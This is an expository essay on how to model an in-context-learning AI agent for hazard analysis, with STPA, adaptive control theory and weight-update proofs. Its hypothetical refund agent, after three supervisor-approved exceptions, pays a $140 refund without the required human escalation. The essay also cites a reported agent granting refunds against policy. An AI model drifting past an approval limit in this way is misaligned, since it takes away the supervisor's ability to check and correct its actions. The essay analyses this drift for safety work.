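# Does an AI agent that learns in context have a fixed control algorithm or a changing one?

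## The question and the terms it needs

A language model agent is a software system in which a language model chooses an action, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses again. The model is a mathematical function whose behavior depends on billions of numbers called weights. Its developers set the weights during training, and the weights normally stay the same, or "frozen", while the agent is in use.

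An agent that is an hour into a task, or that starts the day with notes from the day before, can respond to a request differently from a fresh copy of itself because the model receives different input text. Researchers call this in-context learning, which is a change in a model's behavior, often an improvement, that comes from its input text while its weights stay frozen.

One can describe an AI agent that learns in context either as a fixed decision rule with a large and growing memory or as a decision rule that changes with experience. Control engineers faced a version of this question decades before language models, when they began to build adaptive controllers, which have adjustable parameters and a mechanism that adjusts them during operation. For language model agents, the question matters in hazard analysis, the part of safety engineering that looks for ways a system could cause harm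 before it does. The analyst has to write down what the agent's decision rule is and how it could go wrong.

### How an agent runs

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes an agent as a model, tools (functions that fetch information or act on other systems) and instructions. The agent runs in a loop until the model answers without calling a tool, an error occurs, or the loop reaches its limit on the number of turns. The software that runs the loop is called the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the harness works in Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's machine.

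The harness first assembles a context, the text that the model takes as input. In Codex, the context contains general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of what the agent may do without permission, any standing instructions from the user, the current folder, and then the user's request. The model outputs either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a command that opens a file. If it outputs a tool call, the harness executes the call, appends the call and its result to the context, and queries the model again. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The turn ends when the model outputs a message instead of a tool call. The user's next message starts a new turn, with the earlier messages and tool calls still in the context.

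In Codex, each new context normally begins with an exact copy of the previous one. Even when the user changes the agent's permissions partway through, the harness usually appends a message about the change instead of editing the earlier text. Requests are also stateless, meaning that the harness resends the conversation each time and the model's server does not have to remember it. The server can reuse earlier computation to save time and money, but this gives the model no extra information. So at each step, the only information the model has beyond its weights is in the text it receives.

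That text cannot grow forever, because every model has a context window, a maximum amount of text per query. Once a conversation passes a set length, Codex compacts it, replacing the history with a shorter list of items. One of those items is encrypted, and according to Bolin it "preserves the model's latent understanding of the original conversation". An auditor therefore cannot always read everything the agent retains from earlier in the conversation.

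An agent can also keep information between conversations in persistent memory, which consists of notes or instructions that the harness stores outside the model and loads into later contexts. The agent can then start a new conversation on Tuesday and still act on what happened on Monday.

### How STPA describes a controller

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that grew out of safety engineer Nancy Leveson's work on accidents in complex systems. Its handbook (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) starts from the idea that accidents often happen when no part has broken, because the parts interact in a way that nobody controlled. One of its examples is the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines when sensors on the landing legs signaled touchdown. Unfolding the legs also produced false signals, a known effect that the software's requirements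 left out. The software registered a landing and cut the engines about 40 meters above the surface.

In STPA, a controller is whatever chooses actions on a process and receives feedback from it, such as a pilot, a thermostat, the lander's software or an AI agent. The actions it chooses are called control actions. A controller has a control algorithm, which is its decision rule, and a process model, which is its set of beliefs about the process. In the lander, the leg signals were the feedback, "landed" was the belief in the process model, "if landed, cut the engines" was the control algorithm, and cutting the engines was the control action. The control algorithm worked as its designers wrote it, but the belief was false.

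In control engineering, a control law is the rule that maps the information a controller has now to the action it takes now. The controller state is everything the controller retains from the past that affects its next action. For a language model agent, this state is the context plus any stored notes that the harness will load later.

STPA has four steps. First, the analyst lists the losses the system's stakeholders refuse to accept, and the hazards, which are system states that lead to those losses under worst-case conditions. Second, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they receive. Third, the analyst goes through every control action and asks when a hazard would result if the controller took it, failed to take it, took it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or kept it up for too long or too short a time. Each answer is an unsafe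 control action, or UCA. Fourth, the analyst works backward from each UCA to loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might behave that way, and looks for ways a safe action could go wrong on its way to the process.

*RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to controllers that learn by trial and error, counts five steps because it lists writing safety requirements as a separate step. The word "context" could also cause confusion. In the STPA handbook it means the situation that makes a control action unsafe, such as "during a normal takeoff", not the text that a language model takes as input.

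*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) notes that analysts have only recently begun to apply STPA to the most capable AI systems.

### A refund agent

As a hypothetical example, an online shop runs an agent that handles refund requests. This is an ordinary job for an agent. OpenAI's guide names refund approval as a task that needs too much judgment for a conventional rules engine, and its sample code includes an order agent with a refund tool. The shop's agent can look up orders, and it has three control actions: issue a refund, deny the request, or escalate it to a human supervisor.

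The one firm rule in the instructions is that refunds above $100 must go to a person. Rules like this are standard advice. BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows* reports that OpenAI wants agents to be able to hand high-risk decisions, such as large refunds, to people. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* explains that people who must review everything end up approving without looking, which is why the shop would not send every refund to a supervisor. The shop's $100 rule exists only as text in the agent's instructions, and the refund tool will pay out any amount.

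One morning three customers ask for refunds of $120, $135 and $150 on goods that arrived broken. The agent escalates all three, and the supervisor approves each one as an exception. The approvals return as tool results and stay in the context. Then a fourth customer asks for $140, and the agent issues the refund without escalating. The weights and instructions haven't changed, and the $100 rule is still near the top of the context.

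The example assumes this behavior, and a particular model might well keep escalating all day. But the assumption is not far-fetched, and something like it may already have happened. Amla (2026) retells a hard-to-verify story in *Preventing agentic AI drift* about a customer service agent that began granting refunds against policy after one refund earned a glowing review.

### Two models in symbols

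Write *cₜ* for the context that has built up before step *t*, *xₜ* for the new input at that step (here, a refund request) and *aₜ* for the action. The fixed-law model of the agent is then

*aₜ* = *f*(*cₜ*, *xₜ*)

where *f* is the frozen model together with the parts of the harness that do not change. The function *f* is the same at every step. Only the context grows, as the harness adds each input and action to it and now and then compacts the result.

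The shifting-law model starts from the same function and fills in the first slot. At step *t* the context so far is already settled, so one can treat it as part of the rule and leave only the new input open:

*gₜ*(*x*) = *f*(*cₜ*, *x*), and so *aₜ* = *gₜ*(*xₜ*)

The law now has a subscript because it changes over time. It is *g₁* at the start of the morning, *g₂* after the first request, and so on.

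The two models give the same action at every step, because the second line is only a definition substituted into the first. They also agree over a whole run. Both start from the same context, so they produce the same first action. That action gets the same response from the customer or the supervisor, which leads to the same next context, and the argument repeats. Language models usually have some randomness in their output, so strictly *f* gives a probability for each possible action, but *gₜ* gives the same probabilities.

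A toy version of the refund agent shows where the difference in description lies. Suppose *f* works as follows. It computes a limit from the context: $100 if the context holds fewer than three approved exceptions, and otherwise the largest amount that the supervisor has approved. It issues a refund up to that limit and escalates anything above it. (The toy never denies a request.)

| Request | Exceptions approved so far | Fixed-law model: *f*(context, request) | Shifting-law model: limit inside *gₜ* | Action |
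|---|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | none | escalate | $100 | escalate |
| $135 | $120 | escalate | $100 | escalate |
| $150 | $120, $135 | escalate | $100 | escalate |
| $140 | $120, $135, $150 | issue | $150 | issue |

In the fixed-law model, the limit is an intermediate result that the same rule computes each time from the context. In the shifting-law model, the limit is part of the law, and the law changed between the third and fourth requests. A real AI model contains no such line of code, and nobody can read its rule off the weights in this way, but the identity between the two models holds whatever *f* looks like inside.

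An experiment that records only inputs and actions therefore cannot decide between the fixed-law and shifting-law models. The shifting-law model is also easy to claim. A thermostat that remembers its last reading formally has a new control law every minute, though describing it that way is rarely useful. Conversely, if the shop retrained its agent every night, one could still call the result a fixed law by counting the weights as part of the controller state and the training procedure as part of how that state updates. The analyst chooses where to draw the line between the law and its state, and has to justify that choice with something other than the actions.

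### What could hang on the choice

Suppose someone at the shop has to show that the agent will never pay out more than $100 without a person's approval. Before launch, the shop tested the agent on a thousand requests, each in a fresh context, and the agent escalated every request above the limit. Under the fixed-law model, the tests covered one function on a narrow slice of its possible inputs, while under the shifting-law model they covered *g₁* thoroughly and *g₄* not at all. Both descriptions are true, but they may lead to different work. A tester using the first will probably look for more varied contexts, while a tester using the second will want to know when the law changes and who finds out.

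The fourth step of STPA raises the same issue more sharply because it sorts the causes of a UCA by their place in the controller. Leveson and Thomas list three ways for a control algorithm to be inadequate: the specification is flawed, the implementation is flawed, or the algorithm becomes inadequate over time through change or degradation. They list flaws in the process model separately. These arise when feedback is wrong, late, missing, or never provided for in the design, or when the controller misinterprets or ignores it. The $140 refund could go under either heading. The agent's rule may have changed, or the rule may have stayed the same while the agent came to hold a false belief about what the supervisor allows. An analyst who settles on one explanation early might never check the causes listed under the other.

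This worry may be overdone. The handbook's definition lets a control algorithm draw on "previous control inputs and outputs", so a controller with memory does not automatically count as one whose algorithm changes. Its treatment of tuning makes the boundary of the algorithm even less clear. A PID controller, which is common in industry, has three adjustable numbers that determine how strongly it reacts to an error. Leveson and Thomas put these numbers in the process model, as beliefs about how the process behaves, though most engineers would call them part of the control law. Leveson and Thomas also say that a related modeling mistake, labeling a control action as feedback, usually does no harm, because the search for loss scenarios finds the same problems either way.

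But that reassurance depends on the search covering both sides, and an analyst could use frozen weights as an excuse to skip one. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, point out that traditional hazard analysis worked best for systems that do not learn, adapt or develop new capabilities. The refund agent looks like such a system on paper, because nobody retrains it and its instructions are the ones the shop approved. An analyst who reads "frozen" as "unchanging" could strike out the entry about algorithms that become inadequate over time before asking how a morning of approved exceptions affects the agent.

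## What control theory says about controllers that adapt

Control engineers have built controllers that adjust themselves in operation since the 1950s, but they have never agreed on a test for which ones count as adaptive. Much of the early work was on aircraft. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) explains that high-performance aircraft fly in such varied conditions that a controller with constant settings may work in only a small part of them, so engineers wanted autopilots that could adjust their own settings in flight. In 1957 Drenick and Shahbender defined an adaptive control system as one that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it. Many rival definitions followed, differing over what had to adapt, what it adapted to, how fast, and from whose viewpoint.

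Karl Johan Åström, a control theorist at Lund University in Sweden, wrote in *Adaptive Feedback Control* (1987) that there was still no definition that would let an engineer examine a controller and decide whether it was adaptive. Ordinary feedback also changes a controller's actions in response to events, so a change in behavior isn't enough to make a controller adaptive. As a practical description, Åström treated adaptive control as a kind of nonlinear feedback in which some states change quickly and others slowly, and he called the slow ones parameters. On this description, a change in the control law is a change in state that happens slowly.

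A typical adaptive controller has two loops (Åström, *Adaptive Control: A Way to Deal with Uncertainty*, 1987). The inner loop is ordinary feedback, in which the controller measures the process and acts on it. The outer loop uses the same measurements to estimate how the process behaves, then recalculates the inner loop's settings. Some controllers run the outer loop only occasionally. In auto-tuning, an operator switches it on, waits for good settings and switches it off again.

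Gain scheduling is harder to classify. The controller measures a variable that correlates with changes in the process and uses it to look up its settings in a table. The settings can change while the table stays the same. The toy refund agent works similarly. Its limit rises from $100 to $150, but the rule that computes the limit from past approvals was there from the start.

### A controller with two moving gains

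Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Adaptive Control*, a set of lecture slides, work through a small example. The process is

*dy/dt* = −*ay* + *bu*

One can think of *y* as the speed of a motor and *u* as the voltage that the controller applies. The number *a* is how quickly the motor slows down without power, and *b* is how strongly the voltage drives it. Here *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5. The designer wants the motor to behave like a reference model,

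*dyₘ/dt* = −*aₘyₘ* + *bₘr*

where *r* is the commanded speed and *aₘ* = *bₘ* = 2. This model settles at the commanded speed, and it does so twice as fast as the motor would if someone simply applied a constant voltage. The controller is

*u* = *θ₁r* − *θ₂y*

The two gains, *θ₁* and *θ₂*, determine how strongly the controller reacts to the command and to the measured speed. Substituting the controller into the process gives

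*dy/dt* = −(*a* + *bθ₂*)*y* + *bθ₁r*

This matches the reference model when *bθ₁* = *bₘ* and *a* + *bθ₂* = *aₘ*. So the ideal gains are *θ₁* = 2/0.5 = 4 and *θ₂* = (2 − 1)/0.5 = 2.

A designer who knew *a* and *b* would set these gains and stop there. An adaptive controller has to find them from the error *e* = *y* − *yₘ*, the gap between the motor and the model. The oldest method, the MIT rule, moves each gain in the direction that reduces the squared error. Annaswamy and Fradkov note that it can make a system unstable, especially when there is a lag between measuring the error and adjusting the gains. Later researchers derived a safer rule from stability theory:

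*dθ₁/dt* = −*γre* and *dθ₂/dt* = *γye*

The constant *γ* sets the speed of adaptation. Suppose the motor is at rest, both gains are zero, and the command jumps to 1. The model starts to speed up and the motor doesn't, so the error is negative and *θ₁* rises, which gives the motor power. If the motor later overtakes the model, the error turns positive, *θ₁* falls and *θ₂* rises.

One can describe this controller as a simple linear law whose gains change. With a command of 1 and a measured speed of 0.5, it applies a voltage of 0 when the gains are (0, 0), 2 when they are (2, 0) and 3 when they are (4, 2). The voltage differs for the same command and speed because the law has changed. Bernhardsson and Åström similarly describe a related controller, which re-estimates one parameter at every step, as "clearly a nonlinear time-varying controller".

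One can also count *θ₁*, *θ₂* and *yₘ* as the controller's state. The formula for *u*, the two adjustment rules and the reference model are then four equations that never change, and only the three numbers inside them do. The price is that the law is no longer linear, because the term *θ₂y* multiplies two quantities that both vary. (A transformer, the type of network inside most language models, can do similar algebra on its context while its weights stay frozen.)

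Engineers use both descriptions, for different jobs. To find the ideal gains, the designer treated them as constants in a linear law. To prove that the controller is stable, Bernhardsson and Åström treat the gains as states. They define a single number,

*V* = ½[*e*² + (*bθ₁* − *bₘ*)²/(*bγ*) + (*bθ₂* + *a* − *aₘ*)²/(*bγ*)]

which combines the tracking error with the distance of each gain from its ideal value. Under the adjustment rules, *V* changes at the rate −*aₘe*², so it never rises, and as long as the command stays within bounds the error goes to zero. The error alone would not work as a yardstick, because it can grow for a while as the gains adjust.

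The proof doesn't guarantee that the gains settle at the right values. Åström's 2020 lecture slides, also titled *Adaptive Control*, raise this problem. If the command stays constant, the motor reaches the commanded speed whenever *θ₁* = 2 + *θ₂*, so gains of (2, 0) work as well as (4, 2). The difference appears only when the command changes, because the motor takes twice as long to respond with gains of (2, 0). The command has to vary enough to expose wrong gains, a property that engineers call persistent excitation. An engineer who watches the motor run at a constant speed therefore learns little about the control law.

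Gains can also have the same effect as beliefs. Åström distinguishes direct adaptive controllers, which adjust their gains as in this example, from indirect ones, which estimate *a* and *b* and calculate the gains from the estimates. In STPA terms, the estimates belong in the process model, while the gains, like those of a PID controller, could go there or in the control algorithm. Each pair of estimates here corresponds to one pair of gains. Gains of (2, 0) are ideal for a motor with *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, so a controller with those gains acts exactly like one with the false belief that its motor has those values. The $140 refund was ambiguous in the same way.

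The correspondence breaks down when the estimate of *b* approaches zero, because the calculated gains then grow without limit. Åström warns in his slides that it is "very bad to divide by" this estimate. Direct and indirect controllers can therefore apply the same voltage at a given moment and still fail in different ways, so an analyst has reason to find out where a controller stores what it has learned.

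### Folding the past into the state

The same construction works for any controller whose actions depend on its past. Let *hₜ* be the history up to step *t*, meaning everything the controller has observed and done. Suppose the controller uses a different rule at every step, so that *aₜ* = *πₜ*(*hₜ*). A single fixed rule *π* can reproduce every action by counting the steps in the history, looking up the rule for that step and applying it. The history also grows by a fixed operation, which adds the latest action and observation to the end. If the controller is random, *π* gives probabilities instead of actions. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025), a paper on agents that keep learning from trial and error, defines an agent this way, as a function from histories to probabilities over actions.

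A full history soon becomes too long to work with, so control theorists look for a summary that can replace it. A summary is good enough if the controller can update it using only the latest step and can choose the best next action from the summary alone.

The classic example is dual control, which the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum introduced in *Dual control theory. I* (1960). He argued that the controller of a poorly understood process must use the same actions to steer the process and to learn about it. In *On a class of dual control learning systems* (1964), he described a mix of trial actions, which gather knowledge, and directing actions, which bring the process to the required state.

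Åström's 2020 slides work out a case with a single unknown number:

*yₜ₊₁* = *yₜ* + *buₜ* + noise

The controller has to keep *y* close to zero without knowing *b* or even its sign. In principle the best action depends on every past measurement and action, but Åström shows that three numbers are enough to choose it: the current *y*, the current estimate *b̂* of *b*, and the variance *P*, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. Control theorists call these three numbers the hyperstate.

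If the controller looks only one step ahead, the best action is

*u* = −*b̂y* / (*b̂*² + *P*)

Åström calls this cautious control. Take *y* = 2, *b̂* = 0.5 and *P* = 0.25. A controller that was certain of its estimate would choose *u* = −4, and the cautious one chooses −2. After that action, the variance falls to

*P*·*σ*² / (*σ*² + *u*²*P*)

where *σ*² is the variance of the noise. With *σ*² = 1, *P* drops from 0.25 to 0.125. If *y* and *b̂* had the same values again at the next step, the controller would choose about −2.7. The rule is the same, and the action is bolder because the uncertainty in the state has halved.

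A cautious controller can also act too weakly to learn much, and so keep acting weakly. With *b̂* = 0.1 and *P* = 1, it chooses an action of only about −0.2, and the variance falls from 1 to 0.96. A controller that plans further ahead sometimes disturbs the process on purpose to get better information, as Feldbaum had in mind. Åström computed such control laws numerically for up to 30 steps ahead. Each is one fixed function of the hyperstate and the number of steps left. He admits that the approach is very complicated in practice.

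In dual control, everything the controller learns is a belief about the process. Ortega and Braun designed an agent whose whole policy appears to change. In *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2010), the designer starts with a set of ready-made controllers called operation modes. Each mode combines a prediction of how the environment responds with a policy that suits such an environment. Their Bayesian control rule gives each mode *m* a probability and then chooses actions as follows:

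*P*(action | history) = Σₘ *P*(action | *m*, history) × *P*(*m* | history)

The agent picks a mode at random according to these probabilities, takes the action that the mode recommends and observes the response. Modes that predicted the response well become more probable. Only the probabilities change, not the modes or the rule.

The refund agent could work this way with two modes. In the strict mode, the supervisor approves one exception in ten, and the agent escalates everything above $100. In the lenient mode, the supervisor approves nine in ten, and the agent pays up to $150 itself. Suppose the lenient mode starts with a probability of 1%. The first approved exception raises it to about 8%, the second to 45% and the third to 88%. An agent that happened to escalate the first three requests would then pay the fourth customer's $140 itself with a probability of 88%, even though its control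 law hasn't changed since opening time.

Ortega and Braun also show that such an agent must not count its own actions as evidence. Suppose the agent picks the lenient mode by chance on the first request and pays out $120. In strict mode, it would never make that payment. If the agent treated its own payment as an observation, it would rule out the strict mode before the supervisor had responded. The Bayesian control rule avoids this error by updating only on what the environment does. A language model's context contains both its own past actions and the responses to them, and whether the model treats only the responses as evidence depends on its training.

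The Bayesian control rule doesn't always find the right mode either. Ortega and Braun point out that two hypotheses may differ only in situations that the agent's current policy never reaches, so the agent gets no evidence to tell them apart. They prove convergence under extra conditions that exclude such cases. The refund agent is close to such a case. Once it pays most refunds itself, it rarely escalates, so it sees few of the supervisor decisions that could correct it.

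### The triviality objection

Every history-dependent controller has a fixed law, but this result is so general that it may not mean much. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and early cyberneticist, ran into this problem when he asked whether a machine could reorganize itself. His *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System* (1947) took up the common view that a fully determinate machine could not change its own internal organization. He returned to the subject in *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962). According to the summary in the online notes *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, Ashby defined a system's organization as the rule that takes its present state to its future state. If that rule seems to depend on the current state, the real rule is a different one that includes the dependence and never changes, so strictly speaking nothing reorganizes itself.

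Ashby's argument applies even to an agent that the shop retrains every night, if the weights count as part of the state. If the state also includes the engineers who build the model, the law stays fixed even when they replace the model. A description that fits every possible agent can't help an analyst tell a safe agent from a dangerous one. It becomes informative only after someone draws a boundary around the controller and chooses a time scale.

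*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) draws the boundary precisely, relative to a chosen set of base behaviors called a "basis". Any agent can be described as searching through this set, with its history determining which behavior it follows at each moment. The agent stops learning, relative to the basis, if it eventually settles on one behavior for good. *Ergodic Risk Measures* gives a finite set of policies that do not change over time and fixed neural network weights as two examples of a basis.

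Whether the refund agent learns depends on the choice of basis. If the basis is all rules that issue refunds up to some constant limit and escalate the rest, the agent is learning, because it moves from the $100 rule to the $150 rule after the third approval. If the basis is everything that a frozen model could compute from a whole context, the agent never learns, because it follows one member of that set from the first request to the last. The first basis is more useful for the shop, because both the shop's approval and its rule are about a constant limit.

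The time scale matters in a similar way. During a single request, the earlier conversation is fixed, so one could fairly call the agent's limit a parameter. Over a morning the limit changes, while the weights and instructions stay fixed. Notes in persistent memory may change over days, and the weights change when the shop switches to a new model.

Åström's distinction between parameters and other states requires the parameters to change slowly. Averaging, a standard method for analyzing adaptive controllers, assumes that they do, as Bernhardsson and Åström note. In the motor example, which they simulated at *γ* = 0.2, 1 and 5, the designer can make the gains change faster for the same error by raising *γ*. A language model agent has no such setting. A single approval could change what it does on the next request, and a fresh context can undo the change immediately.

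### Levels of agency and the limits of stability

In *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026), Ali Eslami and Jiangbo Yu of McGill University apply this theory to AI agents inside control loops, such as those that drive vehicles or run industrial plants. They rank the agents in levels, according to what each one has the authority to change while it runs. Each level includes the abilities of the levels below it.

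| Level | What the agent can change while running | Type of system that results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Fixed |
| 2 | Its parameters and memory | Time-varying |
| 3 | Which strategy or tool it uses | Switched |
| 4 | How its components connect | Hybrid, with sudden changes of structure |
| 5 | Its goals and overall design | Hybrid, with a design that also evolves |

They place context accumulation at Level 2 and describe it as "internal state augmentation", which is another name for the fixed-law model. They add that unbounded memory can cause drift. They classify retrieval, in which an agent looks up documents, as a change to the information available to the controller, not to its structure.

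Eslami and Yu define agency more narrowly than their levels suggest. An agent has agency to the extent that it can change its parameters, strategy, workflow or goals during operation. Memory influences its decisions but isn't on that list, so an agent that only accumulated context would be autonomous, in their terms, without having any agency. Yet they also write that adding parameters and memory at Level 2 produces a time-varying system, which sounds more like the shifting-law model. The refund agent would reach Level 3 because it uses tools, but the change that worries the shop happens in its memory and so doesn't count as agency. An analyst who called the limit a parameter would reach the opposite conclusion, and the framework leaves that choice to the analyst.

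The choice has consequences because the stability conditions treat parameters and memory differently. Suppose that a process returns to its target after a disturbance. Let *V* measure its distance from the target, and suppose that *V* shrinks at a rate of at least *γ* per second while the parameters hold still. (This *γ* is a safety margin, unlike the adaptation speed in the motor example.) Moving parameters can push *V* back up. If they move at a speed of at most *ρ*, and *V* responds to them with a sensitivity of *L*, they use up at most *Lρ* of the margin. Stability then requires

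*γ* > *Lρ*

so adaptation must be slow relative to the margin.

Switching between strategies uses up more of the margin. Each switch can multiply *V* by a factor of up to *ν*. If switches happen every *τ* seconds on average, they make *V* grow at a rate of (ln *ν*)/*τ*. The process still settles if

*τ* > ln *ν* / (*γ* − *Lρ*)

This is a dwell-time condition, which sets a minimum average time between switches. Faster adaptation makes the right-hand side larger, so an agent that adapts faster has to switch less often.

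Eslami and Yu tested the condition on a simulated system with two strategies, each stable on its own. With *γ* = 0.609, *ν* = 2.2 and no adaptation, the formula gives a minimum of 1.30 seconds. Their main text puts the simulation's stability boundary at about 1.2 seconds. That agrees with the theory, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so some systems that violate it should still be stable. A figure caption puts the boundary at about 1.35 seconds. If the caption is right, some runs between 1.30 and 1.35 seconds would satisfy the condition and still be unstable, though the gap is small and the constants are estimates. The adaptation speed in a later run (*ρ* = 0.15, with *L* = 0.8) would raise the minimum to about 1.6 seconds.

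Their full condition subtracts penalties for adaptation, delay and switching from *γ*. In a run that settled, the three penalties were 0.120, 0.075 and 0.197, which left 0.217 of the original 0.609. In a run that diverged, they were 2.800, 0.500 and 1.971. Eslami and Yu conclude that the sign of the remainder is a reliable early indicator of instability. Two runs are weak evidence for that, and the penalties in the unstable run added up to almost nine times *γ*, so the runs show little about systems where the remainder is close to zero.

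In another simulation, two control architectures each kept the process stable, but switching between them too often made it unstable. Testing each version of a controller separately can therefore miss hazards caused by switching between them. One remedy is hysteresis, in which the controller switches only after a score has moved well past the point where the two options are equal. This guarantees a minimum time between switches if there is a known limit on how fast the score can change.

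Slow adaptation can also be unsafe. In November 1967 an X-15, an experimental rocket plane, crashed while flying with an adaptive autopilot. In his slides, Åström attributes the crash to logic that did not increase the autopilot's gain fast enough. Eslami and Yu's conditions limit only how fast a controller can adapt, so a designer has to find the minimum safe speed by other means.

Eslami and Yu concede that their assumptions may be hard to verify for systems that involve large language models. For the refund agent, it isn't obvious what *γ* would be, because the error from a wrongly paid refund doesn't shrink by itself. The sensitivity *L* would have to measure how much a change in the agent's rule affects the outcome, and a single sentence in the context might change that rule completely or not at all. Eslami and Yu also leave errors in interpreting language for future work.

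If the limit counts as memory, the restriction on how fast parameters can change doesn't apply to it, but a different requirement does. In Eslami and Yu's most general theorem, memory must shrink to zero along with the error in the process, and in the linear version of their model, old inputs lose their influence over time. A context doesn't fade like this. The morning's three approvals are still there word for word at closing time unless the harness has compacted them or started a new conversation.

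## Proofs that context acts like a change of weights

Control engineers can treat the changing gains of an adaptive controller as state inside a fixed law. In 2025, researchers at Google did the reverse for transformers, proving that, for any single output, the context of a model with frozen weights has the same effect as a particular change in those weights. This seems to favor the shifting-law model, because one could write down the new weights that the refund agent had in effect acquired by the fourth request. But the change is different for every input, which makes the result harder to interpret.

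### Attention and the feedforward layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. A transformer passes these vectors through a stack of blocks and uses the last token's final vector to predict the next token. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

Each block has two main parts. The first, attention, combines information from different tokens. It computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from each token. To process the current token, it compares that token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far and turns the comparisons into positive weights that add up to one. These attention weights are recomputed for each input, unlike the model's frozen weights. The output is the weighted average of the values. Suppose the current token has the value (1,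 0). With no context, the output is (1, 0). If the context is one token with the value (1, 2), and both tokens get a weight of one half, the output is (1, 1).

The second part, the feedforward layer, processes each token's vector separately. It takes a vector *z* and computes

*f*(*Wz* + *b*)

where *W* is a matrix of frozen weights, *b* is a frozen vector and *f* stands for the rest of the layer. The feedforward layer never compares tokens, so the context can affect it only by changing *z*, the output of attention.

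### Moving the context into the weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, use this fact to move the context's effect from *z* to *W*. Let *x* be the current token and *C* the context before it. Let *A*(*x*) be the attention output without the context and *A*(*C*, *x*) the output with it. They look for a matrix Δ*W* that makes up for the missing context:

(*W* + Δ*W*) *A*(*x*) = *W* *A*(*C*, *x*)

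Subtracting *W* *A*(*x*) from both sides gives

Δ*W* *A*(*x*) = *W*(*A*(*C*, *x*) − *A*(*x*))

Call the vector on the right *d*. The matrix Δ*W* only has to turn one known vector, *A*(*x*), into another known vector, *d*. This matrix does so:

Δ*W* = *d* *A*(*x*)ᵀ / |*A*(*x*)|²

The product *d* *A*(*x*)ᵀ is a table of numbers whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the *i*th number in *d* times the *j*th number in *A*(*x*). Multiplying this table by *A*(*x*) gives *d* times the sum of the squares of the numbers in *A*(*x*). That sum is |*A*(*x*)|², so dividing by it leaves *d*. Since *b* and *f* stay the same, the layer's output is the same too. This holds as long as *A*(*x*) isn't zero.

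Take the attention outputs from the example, *A*(*x*) = (1, 0) and *A*(*C*, *x*) = (1, 1), and let *W* = diag(1, 2), the matrix that keeps the first number and doubles the second. With the context, the layer computes *W*(1, 1) = (1, 2). The difference between the two attention outputs is (0, 1), so *d* = *W*(0, 1) = (0, 2). As |*A*(*x*)|² = 1, the change in weights, written row by row, is

Δ*W* = [[0, 0], [2, 0]]

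and the patched matrix is *W* + Δ*W* = [[1, 0], [2, 2]]. Multiplying it by (1, 0) gives (1, 2), the same result without the context.

The matrix Δ*W* has rank one, meaning that all its columns are multiples of a single vector, *d*. Whatever vector it acts on, it can only add a multiple of *d*. Rank does not limit the size of the change, so a context that made *d* a thousand times longer would also make Δ*W* a thousand times larger.

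Many other matrices would work as Δ*W*. In the example, its second column could contain any numbers, because the second number in *A*(*x*) is zero. In a revised version of the proof, Dherin and colleagues show that their formula gives the smallest possible change, measured by the sum of the squared entries. This change does not affect the layer's response to any vector perpendicular to *A*(*x*).

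Most transformer blocks also have a skip connection, which adds the attention output directly to the result of the feedforward layer. Changing *W* doesn't correct this added term, so the proof also adds *A*(*C*, *x*) − *A*(*x*) to a constant vector at the end of the layer. In the example, this difference is (0, 1).

Dherin and colleagues call the update "implicit" because the model never carries it out. To check the formula, they trained a one-block transformer on linear regression. Each prompt contained input-output examples from an unknown linear function, followed by a new input whose output the model had to predict. The prediction error was almost identical when the model received only the new input and ran with patched weights instead of seeing the examples.

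### From one block to whole models

The original proof covered only one block, the last token of the input, and the first token of the answer. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended it to every position in the text and to later blocks. The paper also added layer normalization, which rescales vectors inside a block, and corrected the treatment of skip connections, because the original proof left out part of the feedforward layer's input. Each position needs its own Δ*W*, which still has rank one.

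They tested the result on a five-layer transformer trained on linear regression, with sequences of 51 tokens, and reported an excellent match between the formula and the model's predictions. They also found that, for a given task, the pattern of similarity between patches at different positions looked much the same in every block, but the last token's patches showed no consistent relationship from block to block. The proof covers only one step of text generation.

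*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to the designs of current language models. Gemma, a family of open models from Google, has no constant vector at the end of the feedforward layer to which the skip-connection correction could be added. The proof instead changes a trainable vector that multiplies the layer's output number by number. It calculates the change by dividing each number in the required correction by the corresponding number in the output. This fails if an output number is zero and produces very large changes if one is close to zero.

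For a model with many blocks, the procedure first runs the frozen model with the full context and records the output of every block. Then, starting from the first block, it chooses a patch for each block that reproduces the recorded output. Because each patched block gives the next one the right input, the final output also matches. Computing the patches that replace the context therefore requires the context itself and a full run of the original model.

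Goldwaser and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 1B, which has about a billion weights. One prompt asked for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. At every step, they computed new patches that encoded the prompt and all the text generated so far, and compared the patched model's next token with the original's. With 32-bit numbers, the tokens always matched. With bfloat16, a less precise 16-bit format, 87.5% matched, and a more stable version of the formula raised this to 100%. The method also worked on Gemma 3 4B with an image in the context, and on Falcon 7B, whose tokens matched in 16-bit arithmetic even without the more stable formula.

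When the two models disagreed, the test put the original model's token into the text before continuing. The experiment therefore checks whether the patches reproduce each next token given the same history, the case the theorem covers. It doesn't show that a model patched once could write the rest of the answer by itself.

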